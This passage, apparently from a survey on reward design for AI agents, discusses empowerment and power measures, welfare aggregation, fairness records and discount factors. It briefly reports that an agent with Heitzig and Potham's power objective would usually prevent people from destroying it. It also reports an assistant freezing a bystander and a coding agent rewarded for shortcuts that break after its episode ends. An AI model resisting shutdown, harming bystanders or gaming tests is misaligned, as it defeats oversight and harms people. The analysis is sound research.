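Entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and later states, plus the uncertainty about those states that remains once the actions are known. The second term is zero in a deterministic environment. When outcomes are partly random, a helper could raise the score by making the floor slippery, which gives the leader more possible positions but less control over them.

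In one test, the leader needed to pass through a door that only the helper could hold open. With a long look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper learned to hold it open without knowing that the leader wanted an apple on the other side. In another test, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. With a short look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader can reach few places from a dead end. As in the child example, the leader wants something that lies in a state with fewer options. A longer look-ahead solved the problem in this small grid, where the leader can walk back out of the corridor. It would not help with a choice that permanently closes off others.

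Helpers rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did well in larger games. In a foraging game that requires two players to pick each apple, they did about as well as helpers that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, they protected the leader better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's reward changes only when somebody catches the leader, whereas immediate choice gives the helper feedback at every step. But in both games they calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, which a designer would not have for a real person.

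### Measuring the chance of reaching goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, bring goals back in, but only as possibilities. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the second worker has a finished box. The agent forms no belief about which goal a person has. For each possible goal g, it calculates the person's capability C in state s:

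- C(s, g) = 1 if s satisfies the goal.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is terminal and does not satisfy it.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ_h × the expected value of C in the next state.

The factor γ_h is between 0 and 1, so C is a discounted probability of reaching the goal. If the second worker is certain to finish a box in ten steps and γ_h = 0.99, then C = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the worker has a 50% chance of finishing it in ten steps and otherwise never finishes it, C is about 0.45. The calculation uses a model of how the person would behave, including the mistakes they would make, if they had that goal.

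Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. With ζ = 2, somebody who can choose between two certain goals has

log₂(1² + 1²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

and somebody who can choose among four goals, each with a probability of one half, has

log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

With ζ = 1, both people would have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the four unreliable goals are worth no more than a single certain one. These sums leave out the full definition's requirement that every state satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps I from being negative.

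Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, and the power from two independent situations must add up. The conditions require only that ζ be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham choose 2 for symmetry. With this value, and without the full definition's minimum of zero, a person who can choose any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and a person whose outcome is pure chance among those k has −log₂ k bits.

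The condition that forces ζ above 1 is open to challenge. Under this condition, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. With ζ = 2, raising the chance of reaching a goal from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the sum, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. An agent with this reward would gain more by perfecting what a person can nearly do already than by giving them a first real chance at something difficult, even if the difficult thing is what they want.

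The formula handles both of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples. The useless switches leave every C at 0, while the helpful interface gives four goals a C of 1, which works out to 2 bits. Swapping the two buttons lowers each C from 0.9 to 0. Their simulations suggest that the choice of measure matters in ordinary cases too. They generated 1,000 random worlds of 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings, even though every outcome in these worlds was a possible goal and no buttons were swapped.

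The drawback is that the designer needs a list of goals, a model of the world and a model of how people pursue each goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives an exact method that works backwards from the final states and an approximate one that uses reinforcement learning. The exact method has to be repeated for every goal. If every set of states could be a goal, a world with only 20 states would have over a million goals. Allowing only single states as goals keeps the list short, and it makes the calculation much faster in worlds where each state has only one history.

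The list of goals also affects the result. If the designer replaces "eat dinner" with ten goals for ten different dishes, dinner gets up to ten times the weight in the sum. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen list can distort the measure, and they suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as the agent learns more. This would give the family's wish for a child more weight, but it brings back some of the guesswork about goals that the measure was meant to avoid.

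Heitzig and Potham then combine I across people and over time, and find that an agent with the resulting objective would usually prevent people from destroying it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that individual power or any other measure they study is a safe objective by itself.

### Menus and confirmations

Because C takes mistakes into account, offering more choices can reduce a person's power. Suppose that each item on a menu of k items satisfies a different goal, and that the person picks the item they want with probability

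e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. An agent that maximises empowerment would make the menu as long as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that individual power is highest at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 items. Power is 1.80 bits for 5 items, 2.40 bits for 19 and 2.08 bits for 50.

This limit is loose, however. With 19 items, the person gets the one they want only 53% of the time, and with ζ = 2 the success rate under the best menu is not far above one half unless the person chooses almost at random. Raising ζ to 3 shortens the menu to nine or ten items and raises the success rate to about 70%. A designer who wants to avoid frustrating people would probably want a higher ζ than the symmetry argument suggests.

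Mistakes also give the agent a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose that a person wants the agent to do either A or B, and that each time they speak they say the wrong one with probability ε. The agent commits to acting once it has heard the same instruction k times in a row, counting the original order. If any of the k answers differ, they start again. The person's capability for either goal is then

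C = γ_h^k·(1−ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k·(1 − (1−ε)^k − ε^k))

The numerator is the discounted chance of k correct answers in one round, and the denominator accounts for rounds that start again. With γ_h = 0.99 and ε = 10%, the results are:

| Times the person must say it | Chance of the right result in the end | Average steps | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confirmation) | 90% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 (one confirmation) | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
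| 3 (two confirmations) | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The best choice is for the person to give the order and confirm it once. A second confirmation prevents few further mistakes, and the added delay outweighs that benefit. The best number of confirmations depends on γ_h. At γ_h = 0.9, C is 0.81 without confirmation and 0.77 with one, so the agent should obey immediately. Heitzig and Potham note that an agent that maximises empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because that measure leaves out human error.

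Their calculation assumes that the agent cares only about the person's power at the moment it chooses k, and that it keeps its commitment. An agent that also values the person's later power has a reason to delay any irreversible choice, since the person has fewer options afterwards, but here the commitment prevents it from delaying. Heitzig and Potham argue more generally that an agent with their objective would make binding commitments when it could, because people can plan better if they know what it will do.

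### Training a coding assistant to empower programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to find and fix the part based on a wrong guess. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the predictable parts and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

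The method, called Empower, needs only examples of finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation. The researchers used 4,138 programming problems, each with one solution written by the language model that later played the programmer.

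Empower was compared with the same assistants without training, with a version that cut off suggestions after ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and with assistants trained to continue for 10, 20 or a random number of tokens. The test set had 554 competitive programming problems. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

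| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six comparisons, though its two-point lead in the fifth row is about the size of the standard errors. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had more of their suggestions accepted than Empower but led to fewer correct programs, so acceptance alone is a poor measure of help.

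Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers chose this pair after a pilot study.

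Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more than the other assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9. Empower also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions was not statistically significant.

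The human study is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops sooner. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective, because it did not include an assistant trained by another method to make short suggestions. The study also required a continuation to have a probability of at least about 6%, compared with about 80% in the simulations.

The objective also covers a much shorter time than the word "empower" suggests. Ellis and colleagues set γ = 0 in the definition of effective empowerment, which leaves only the immediate effect of the programmer's next token. They then replace that effect with an upper bound, the unpredictability of the token. A token can be hard to predict and still make no difference, such as the name of a variable. The training signal doesn't depend on whether the program works, or on what the programmer can do the next day. An assistant trained this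 way would therefore write the predictable lines both for people who only want the code and for beginners who need to practise writing it.

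## Combining the futures of many people

A coding assistant may affect only one programmer, but an agent in a kitchen, in a workshop or on a road can affect many people, and what helps one of them can hinder another. Even if a designer can score each person's future, as an expected return or as power measured in bits, the agent needs a rule for combining the scores into one number, and the choice of rule can change what the agent does.

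### Four rules

Alamdari and colleagues offer four rules for this:

- The weighted sum adds up everyone's expected returns, each multiplied by that person's caring coefficient.
- The worst-off rule averages the guesses about each person first, then counts only the person with the lowest weighted result.
- The worst-case rule counts only the lowest figure from any value function on the list, with no averaging.
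- The loss-only rule works like the sum, but caps each value at its starting level, so that gains earn nothing.

They illustrate three of these with an example in which several agents enter a grid at different points. Each wants to play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next agent, and loses a point per step. The acting agent gives its own reward a coefficient of 1 and the others' returns a coefficient of 10. With the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it shortens the walk of the agent who has farthest to go. With the loss-only rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

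The worst-off and worst-case rules differ only when the acting agent is unsure about somebody. Suppose an agent has finished with a shared ladder and can leave it in any of four places without affecting its own reward. Ana, Ben and Chloe will each need the ladder once, and each loses one point for every minute spent fetching it. There is a 90% chance that Chloe has a key to the shed. All coefficients are 1.

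| Place | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Worst-off | Worst case | Loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall (where it was) | −3 | −5 | −10 | −18 | −10 | −10 | −18 |
| Landing | −1 | −1 | −12 | −14 | −12 | −12 | −20 |
| Shed | −6 | −6 | −4 with a key, −14 without | −17 | −6 | −14 | −22.4 |
| Yard | −8 | −8 | −8 | −24 | −8 | −8 | −26 |

The sum favours the landing, the worst-off rule the shed, the worst-case rule the yard, and the loss-only rule the hall.

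All four choices are open to objection. The landing saves Ana and Ben six minutes between them but lengthens Chloe's walk, which was already the longest. Choosing the yard makes everyone spend eight minutes to guard against a missing key, and the agent would choose it even if the chance of a missing key were one in a million, because the worst-case rule ignores how likely each possibility is. Alamdari and colleagues suggest this rule for avoiding rare disasters, where such caution is easier to justify. The loss-only rule leaves Chloe ten minutes from the ladder because she was that far away to begin with. It suits an agent that should not interfere, but it also preserves any existing unfairness.

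The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for the weighted sum, based on assumptions about rational choice. The weakness of the sum is that it can leave one person out. In another example from the 2021 paper, the acting agent must return a mail room key that five others may need, and its bonus is α₂ times the share of them who can still get into the mail room. At α₂ = 1, the agent leaves the key in a room that two of the five can enter. At α₂ = 5, it chooses a room open to four, because access for the fifth person is worth only one extra step. It takes the key to the common area, which is open to all, only at α₂ = 25. The worst-off rule would give no credit for either of the first two rooms, since each excludes someone.

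That rule has the opposite weakness, since it counts only the worst-off person. In the garden experiment, where a fence protects the owner's flowers but lengthens another walker's path, the weighted sum always counts the longer path against the fence. With equal coefficients, the worst-off rule would give no weight to the longer path as long as the owner remained worse off than the walker.

Alamdari and colleagues mention a compromise called the generalized Gini rule, which gives the largest weight to the person with the lowest expected return, the next largest to the next lowest, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, putting the ladder in the shed scores −35 and putting it on the landing scores −39, so the agent puts it in the shed.

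Caring coefficients can have the opposite of their intended effect under the worst-off rule, because the formula multiplies each person's return by their coefficient before taking the minimum. If returns are negative, a larger coefficient makes a person look worse off, so the agent helps them. If returns are positive, it makes them look better off, so the agent neglects the person the designer meant to favour.

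Both the sum and the worst-off rule also require measuring everyone's benefits on a common scale. Multiplying people's benefits together, which economists call Nash welfare, partly avoids this requirement, because making one person's numbers ten times larger makes every option's product ten times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the benefits must be positive and have a meaningful zero, so this method doesn't work for a workshop where every step loses a point.

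### One number for everybody's power

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power, I, with a formula that lies between the sum and the worst-off rule:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

The sum covers all the people, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much extra weight those with little power receive. Since I is measured in bits, a person who can choose among N goals, each achievable with certainty, adds 1/N^ξ to the sum. With ξ = 1, a person with only one such goal adds 1, a person with two adds 1/2, and a person with eight adds 1/8. The agent tries to keep the total small, so it gains most by helping people with few options.

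As ξ approaches zero, P ranks outcomes for a fixed group by their total bits. As ξ grows, the ranking comes to depend only on the least powerful person's power. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. One is that adding somebody with unlimited power must leave P unchanged. Another is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise P, provided that it does not reverse their order. An agent dividing money between two people would therefore split it equally if bits of power rise in proportion to money. It would favour one of them only if each extra amount of money added sufficiently more power than the last.

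The formula also limits what one person can lose for the benefit of others. Suppose k + 1 people have one bit of power each, and the agent could take away one person's bit while giving the other k as much power as it liked. Before the change, the sum is (k + 1)/2^ξ. Afterwards, the person with no choice adds 1 and the others each add a positive amount, so the sum is above 1. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the sum was at most 1 before the change, so it rises and P falls, however much power the others gain.

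At ξ = 1, this protects a person against gains to only one other. With two others, modest gains can outweigh the loss. If each of them goes from two options to five while the third person loses their only choice, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4 and P rises. The protection holds against gains to at most three others at ξ = 2, and 1,023 at ξ = 10. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to everyone else alive would take a ξ of about 33. The 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham gives ξ = 1 as an example of a value that protects a last bit, but it does so only against gains to one other person.

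The case for a strong priority is that one bit is very little, because the measure covers everything a person might want to achieve. Losing the last bit therefore means losing nearly all control over one's life. Heitzig and Potham appeal to minimal individual rights and worry mainly that AI systems could disempower people. A high ξ also makes it harder for an agent to justify ruining somebody by predicting enormous benefits for a few others, and such predictions may be wrong.

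But Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may look extreme. At ξ = 10, giving one powerless person a first bit counts for more than any improvement in the lives of 1,023 people who have one bit each. If the person is very hard to help, the agent could devote almost all its resources to the attempt. A high ξ also magnifies mistakes. Underestimating someone's power by one bit multiplies their term by 2^ξ, or 1,024 at ξ = 10, so the agent may concentrate on a person whose abilities it has failed to notice.

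The formula does not create a right in the usual sense either. The limit of 2^ξ − 1 applies when the others already have one bit each. If they have none, giving two of them a first bit outweighs taking one person's last bit, for any ξ. A designer who wants a guarantee for each person would have to add it as a separate constraint. Heitzig and Potham consider using their measure as a constraint, but on the total, so gains to some people could still offset another's loss.

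### Bystanders to somebody else's assistant

Most assistants serve a particular user, which amounts to using a weighted sum in which everyone else has a weight of 0. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues measured how this can affect a bystander. At each step, they used effective empowerment to estimate how much the bystander's actions influenced later states, then summed these estimates over an episode with a discount factor of 0.99. By their definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, which they chose to be one that acts at random.

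The researchers generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The user and the bystander walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached, and boxes could block their way. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment. The other, called goal inference, tried to get the user to their goal. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander.

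| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The researchers suggest that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. Wrong guesses about the user's goal probably did not cause this, since the assistant could observe the goal, according to the appendix. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because its estimate of the user's future already assumed that the bystander would move at random. That assumption, rather than any concern for the bystander, explains its restraint. With a more accurate model of the bystander, it might have found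 freezing worthwhile.

The definition counts any drop, however small, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much. An assistant that was equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score 50%, so most of the table is less alarming than the 96%. The percentages also depend on the baseline, which is an assistant that acts randomly. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. It would not count under the loss-only rule, because the bystander was no worse off than at the start.

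The estimate also covered only three steps ahead, in episodes of 50 steps. It can detect that boxes have shut a bystander in, but it includes later losses only once they are within three steps, and never includes losses after the episode ends. The experiment is good evidence that helping one person can restrict another, but it provides little evidence about their long-term prospects.

To remedy this, the researchers tried a joint objective that added the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. They tested it on 110 other layouts. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. People may not want to pay for an assistant that values a passer-by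 as much as it values them. With several bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what actions each of them can take.

A mixed rule might suit this situation better. The assistant could earn reward for the user's gains but lose reward whenever it left a bystander worse off than they would have been without it. The assistant would have no reason to give up the user's goals merely to make a bystander better off. The researchers did not test this rule, which would still need a coefficient for the bystander's losses.

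### Keeping a record of who has benefited

Fairness can also depend on what people received earlier. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. In the first, country A gets 40,000 in the first two months and country B gets 40,000 in the last two. In the second, each country gets 10,000 a month. The totals are equal, but under the first plan, people in country B wait two months for any protection. A designer who cares about this has to assess fairness during the process, for example every month, as well as at the end.

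The designer has to include the past in the state, as with a reward that favours improving lives. Here, that means recording who has received what, so that the acting agent can tell whose turn it is.

The result also depends on whether the designer combines across people or over time first. Suppose that A does better in January and B does better by the same amount in February. If the designer first combines the two countries' results for each month, both months count as unfair, but if the designer first adds up each country's results over time, the differences cancel out. Heitzig and Potham combine across people first, partly because this gives a measure of everyone's power at a particular moment, but they also describe a version that starts with each person's lifetime power.

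A complete record causes trouble over long periods, because its totals keep growing and the agent keeps meeting numbers it has never seen in training. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, let old benefits fade instead. Each person's record is

Zₜ = γₚ·Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ is the benefit received at step t and γₚ is a discount factor for the past, separate from the γ that discounts future rewards. If nobody can receive more than 1 per step, a record with γₚ = 0.99 can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, however long the process runs. A benefit loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

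A fading record can also be fairer to people who were there first. If Alice is alone for ten steps and then Bob joins, an agent with a complete record may give Bob everything until he catches up, even though nobody took anything from him. Alice waits less if the record fades.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten simulated people and two items to hand out per step. Two of the people always had high needs, so an agent that gave the items to whoever benefited most would keep choosing them. Agents with a complete record learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they did no better than agents with no memory. Agents with fading records still learned to share. The best γₚ depended on the fairness rule. Nash welfare needed only 0.9, while the worst-off rule needed 0.99 because its score changes less often.

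The comparison leaves out a simpler remedy, which is to store only how far each person is ahead of the person who has received least. Alamdari and colleagues included agents that did this in *Remembering to Be Fair*. The stored numbers stay small as long as the agent shares evenly, and they still reflect old inequalities.

Kumar and Yeoh's fairness reward also has a weakness, because an agent could in principle neglect somebody for most of the episode and make up for it at the end. The reward at each step is the change in the welfare score, so without future discounting the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. With γₚ = 0.9, the final score mostly reflects the last ten or twenty steps.

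Whether old benefits should lose weight over time depends on how long their effects last. If each step is a day and γₚ is 0.99, a lesson a pupil missed a year ago has less than 3% of its original weight, even if the pupil still cannot do fractions because of it.

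## How a discount factor shrinks later wellbeing

In Kumar and Yeoh's method, a person's past benefits lose a constant fraction of their weight at every step. The acting agent's discount factor, γ, similarly reduces the weight of future rewards by a constant fraction for each step of delay. A reward T steps away has weight γ^T in the return. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 99% of its value after a delay of one step, 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

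Two other figures make a discount factor easier to read:

- The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps.
- The half-life is ln 2/(−ln γ) steps, the delay that halves a reward's weight. At γ = 0.99 it is about 69 steps.

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb for how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and the first 300 carry about 95%. A large enough effect beyond the horizon can still matter.

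### The length of a step

Suppose an agent's action today will harm somebody in ten years. The harm is 3,650 steps away if the agent acts once a day, but only ten steps away if it acts once a year.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of the harm, daily steps | Weight of the harm, yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | about 10^−167 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | about 10^−16 | 0.90 |
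| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.026 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.69 | 0.999 |

A discount factor has no ethical meaning until the designer fixes the length of a step. With yearly steps, γ = 0.99 gives people's wellbeing thirty years from now 74% as much weight as their wellbeing today. With daily steps, it gives wellbeing one year from now less than 3% as much.

Designers can make an agent short-sighted by accident. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) points out that if γ stays the same while the time steps get shorter, the agent's horizon in real time shrinks towards zero. To keep the same horizon, the designer has to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. For example, a γ of 0.99 per year becomes about 0.99997 per day.

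*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which starts from the real-time horizon that the designer wants:

γ = 1 − (length of a step)/(desired horizon)

For a horizon of 100 time units, γ is 0.9 with steps of ten units and 0.99 with steps of one unit. The two values give nearly the same discount over ten units, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904.

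A γ close to 1 can still mean a short horizon. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents for a team video game in which each step took 0.133 seconds and a game could last tens of thousands of steps. The base agent's γ of 0.9993 gave it a horizon of 180 seconds, so an event ten minutes ahead had only about 4% of its full weight. With daily steps, the same γ would give a horizon of nearly four years. When the researchers continued training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, the agent won more often, though each further increase helped less.

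### When the agent stops avoiding a later harm

Suppose that an action gives the acting agent g points now and costs another person h points T steps later. If the caring coefficient for that person is α, the action changes the agent's return by g − αγ^T·h. The agent refrains only if

αγ^T·h > g

Solving for T gives the longest delay at which it still refrains:

T < ln(αh/g)/(−ln γ)

With g = 1, h = 100, α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 458 steps. If each step is a day, an agent with this reward would give up one point now to prevent a loss of 100 points a year from now, but would cause the same loss two years from now to gain one point now.

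Larger harms extend the limit only a little, because h appears inside a logarithm. Doubling the harm adds one half-life, or 69 steps. Even a harm of a million points no longer outweighs a gain of one point if it is more than about 1,375 steps away, which is less than four years of daily steps. Delaying a harm by 458 steps has the same effect on the agent's choice as cutting its probability from 100% to 1%.

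To compensate with a larger caring coefficient, the designer would have to set it above g/(h·γ^T), which doubles every 69 steps. For the harm of 100 points, the coefficient must exceed 1 at 458 steps, about 232 at 1,000 steps, and about 85 trillion at 3,650 steps. A single coefficient also applies to effects that come soon, so at α = 232 the agent would give up 229 points now to save somebody one point on the next step. This is a more extreme version of the wasteful help in the workshop. A coefficient that grew with delay at the right rate would avoid this problem, but it would have the same effect as not discounting other people's rewards.

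Discounting also rewards the agent for postponing harm. At γ = 0.99, delaying a harm by 69 steps is worth as much to the agent as halving it. If an agent managing a building makes one decision a day, it gains as much by delaying a boiler failure for ten weeks as by preventing half of the damage, though the tenants would probably prefer that it prevent the damage.

### Harms that last

Many harms continue after they begin, such as an injury, a lost skill or a closed-off career. If a person loses h points at every step, starting T steps from now and never ending, the losses add up to

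γ^T·h/(1−γ)

The agent refrains if α times this sum exceeds g. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ) is 100, so a permanent loss of one point per step counts the same as a single loss of 100 points. The limit is therefore 458 steps again. If each step is a day, an agent would take a single point today even if it made somebody else lose one point every day, permanently, starting in about fifteen months.

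The discount factor also affects how the agent compares short harms with long ones. A loss that lasts n steps counts for (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) times the loss per step. At γ = 0.99, that is about 95 for 300 steps and 100 for a loss that never ends. With daily steps, an injury that heals in ten months therefore counts 95% as much as one that never heals. If preventing the permanent injury took slightly more than 5% extra effort, the agent would prevent the temporary one instead. At γ = 0.9999, the ten-month injury counts only 3% as much as the permanent one.

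### A delay in the workshop

When both workers in the workshop act at the same time and γ = 1, the first worker returns the key if its caring coefficient is above 1/90, because returning the key takes one point from the first worker and saves the second worker 90.

The following is an extension of this example from Alamdari and colleagues, not one of their results. Suppose that the second worker's benefit comes T steps after the first worker loses its point, and that γ is below 1. The switching point becomes

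α₂ = 1/(90γ^T)

At γ = 0.99, the smallest weight on the second worker's rewards that stops the agent from keeping the key rises from 0.011 with no delay to 0.030 after 100 steps and 0.44 after 365. It passes 1 at about 448 steps, and beyond that delay the agent keeps the key even if it weights the second worker's rewards the same as its own. The first worker's shift takes about 25 steps, so this delay is roughly 18 shifts.

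Delay also leaves the designer much less room for error in choosing the coefficient. Any coefficient between 0.02 and 0.99 gave the same behaviour when there was no delay. But an agent with a coefficient of 0.02 stops returning the key once the benefit is more than 58 steps away, while an agent with 0.99 continues up to about 446 steps.

### Two discount factors

The sequential version of the reward can contain two discount factors. The acting agent's γ applies until it finishes. The other person's expected return, V(s′), is then added to the last step, and that return may include a discount factor of its own, which can be called γₒ. If the acting agent takes N steps, an event that comes k steps after the other person's first step has weight

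γ^N·γₒ^k

Alamdari and colleagues multiply the final bonus by an extra γ because the other person starts one step after the acting agent's last action. If γ and γₒ are equal, the formula discounts the two stages as one long sequence.

Suppose the acting agent finishes in 25 steps with γ = 0.99, and something important happens to the next person 50 steps into their turn. If γₒ is also 0.99, the event has a weight of 0.47. If γₒ is 0.9, its weight is 0.004, and raising the acting agent's own γ to 1 only increases that to 0.005. A designer who copies a value function from another project therefore also copies the discount factor it was built with.

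The formula has no term for the time between the two stages. If the second worker arrives a month after the first one leaves, the second worker's return counts as if they had arrived immediately, unless the designer builds the gap into the value function. Leaving the gap out means that return isn't discounted for the delay, but it can also hide changes during the month, such as wood rotting. The version for agents acting at the same time needs only one discount factor, because the acting agent receives everyone's rewards as they occur.

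### Where the episode ends

Reinforcement learning usually divides training into episodes, each a single attempt at a task. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state or a step limit. The return includes only the rewards the agent receives during the episode. With N steps left, an effect T steps away has weight γ^T if T is at most N, and zero otherwise.

This holds even at γ = 1, when every step inside the episode counts fully. A large enough α can in principle outweigh any discount factor above zero, but it can't make up for the episode ending, because later wellbeing then has a weight of zero. If the episode stops at step 200 and the second worker needs the key at step 201, the first worker has no reason to return it.

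The end of an episode gives the agent a stronger reason to postpone harm than discounting does. Delaying a harm by one half-life halves its effect on the return, but moving it from the last step of the episode to the step after removes that effect completely. For example, a coding agent could be rewarded for a shortcut that passes today's tests but breaks next month, after the episode has ended.

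The bonus at the terminal state avoids the problem by adding an estimate of later returns to the episode's last step. The designer then needs a source for that estimate, such as feedback on what happened after the episode.

### Discounting in language-model training

In language-model training, a step can be a token or a turn (one message or tool call and the response to it). A γ of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, which could be a single sentence if each step is a token or a long series of tool calls if each step is a turn.

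Most of this training avoids the issue by not discounting. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls γ = 1 common practice for language models and uses it with a single reward on the final token. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that setting γ = 1 keeps long answers from being penalised relative to short ones. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would have about 0.004% of its full weight at the first token.

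The episode still ends. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup. When the language model produces its end-of-answer token, it enters a state where it can earn no more reward. If it reaches the length limit first, the episode ends there and the checker scores what it has written.

Length limits vary widely with the task. *TRE* (2026) sets γ to 1 and limits chat answers to 1,024 tokens, the longest the scoring model saw in its own training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets a limit of about 16,000 tokens for mathematics and programming problems. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts research agents with a small budget of tool calls and raises it to 75 turns as they improve, because extra turns early in training mostly prolong failed attempts.

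Some methods let an episode run past the amount of text that a model can read at once. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents with working limits of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When an agent nears the limit, it summarizes its work and continues from there, up to three times per episode. The method uses γ = 1 and one final reward for whether the task was done correctly. It was used in training the open model GLM-5.2. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also allows several sessions in one episode, including sessions that the agent delegates to copies of itself, and gives a single outcome reward when the whole attempt is complete.

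The company Cursor uses a similar chain of summaries for its coding model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), every token in the chain receives credit from the final reward, and difficult tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls. The reward covers succinct code and good engineering practice as well as correctness, which may help whoever maintains the code later. Cursor subtracts a separate penalty for length to discourage unnecessary work. This penalizes the agent for taking longer without shrinking the value of a good result, so it could also suit a designer who wants a fast agent but cares about people's later wellbeing.

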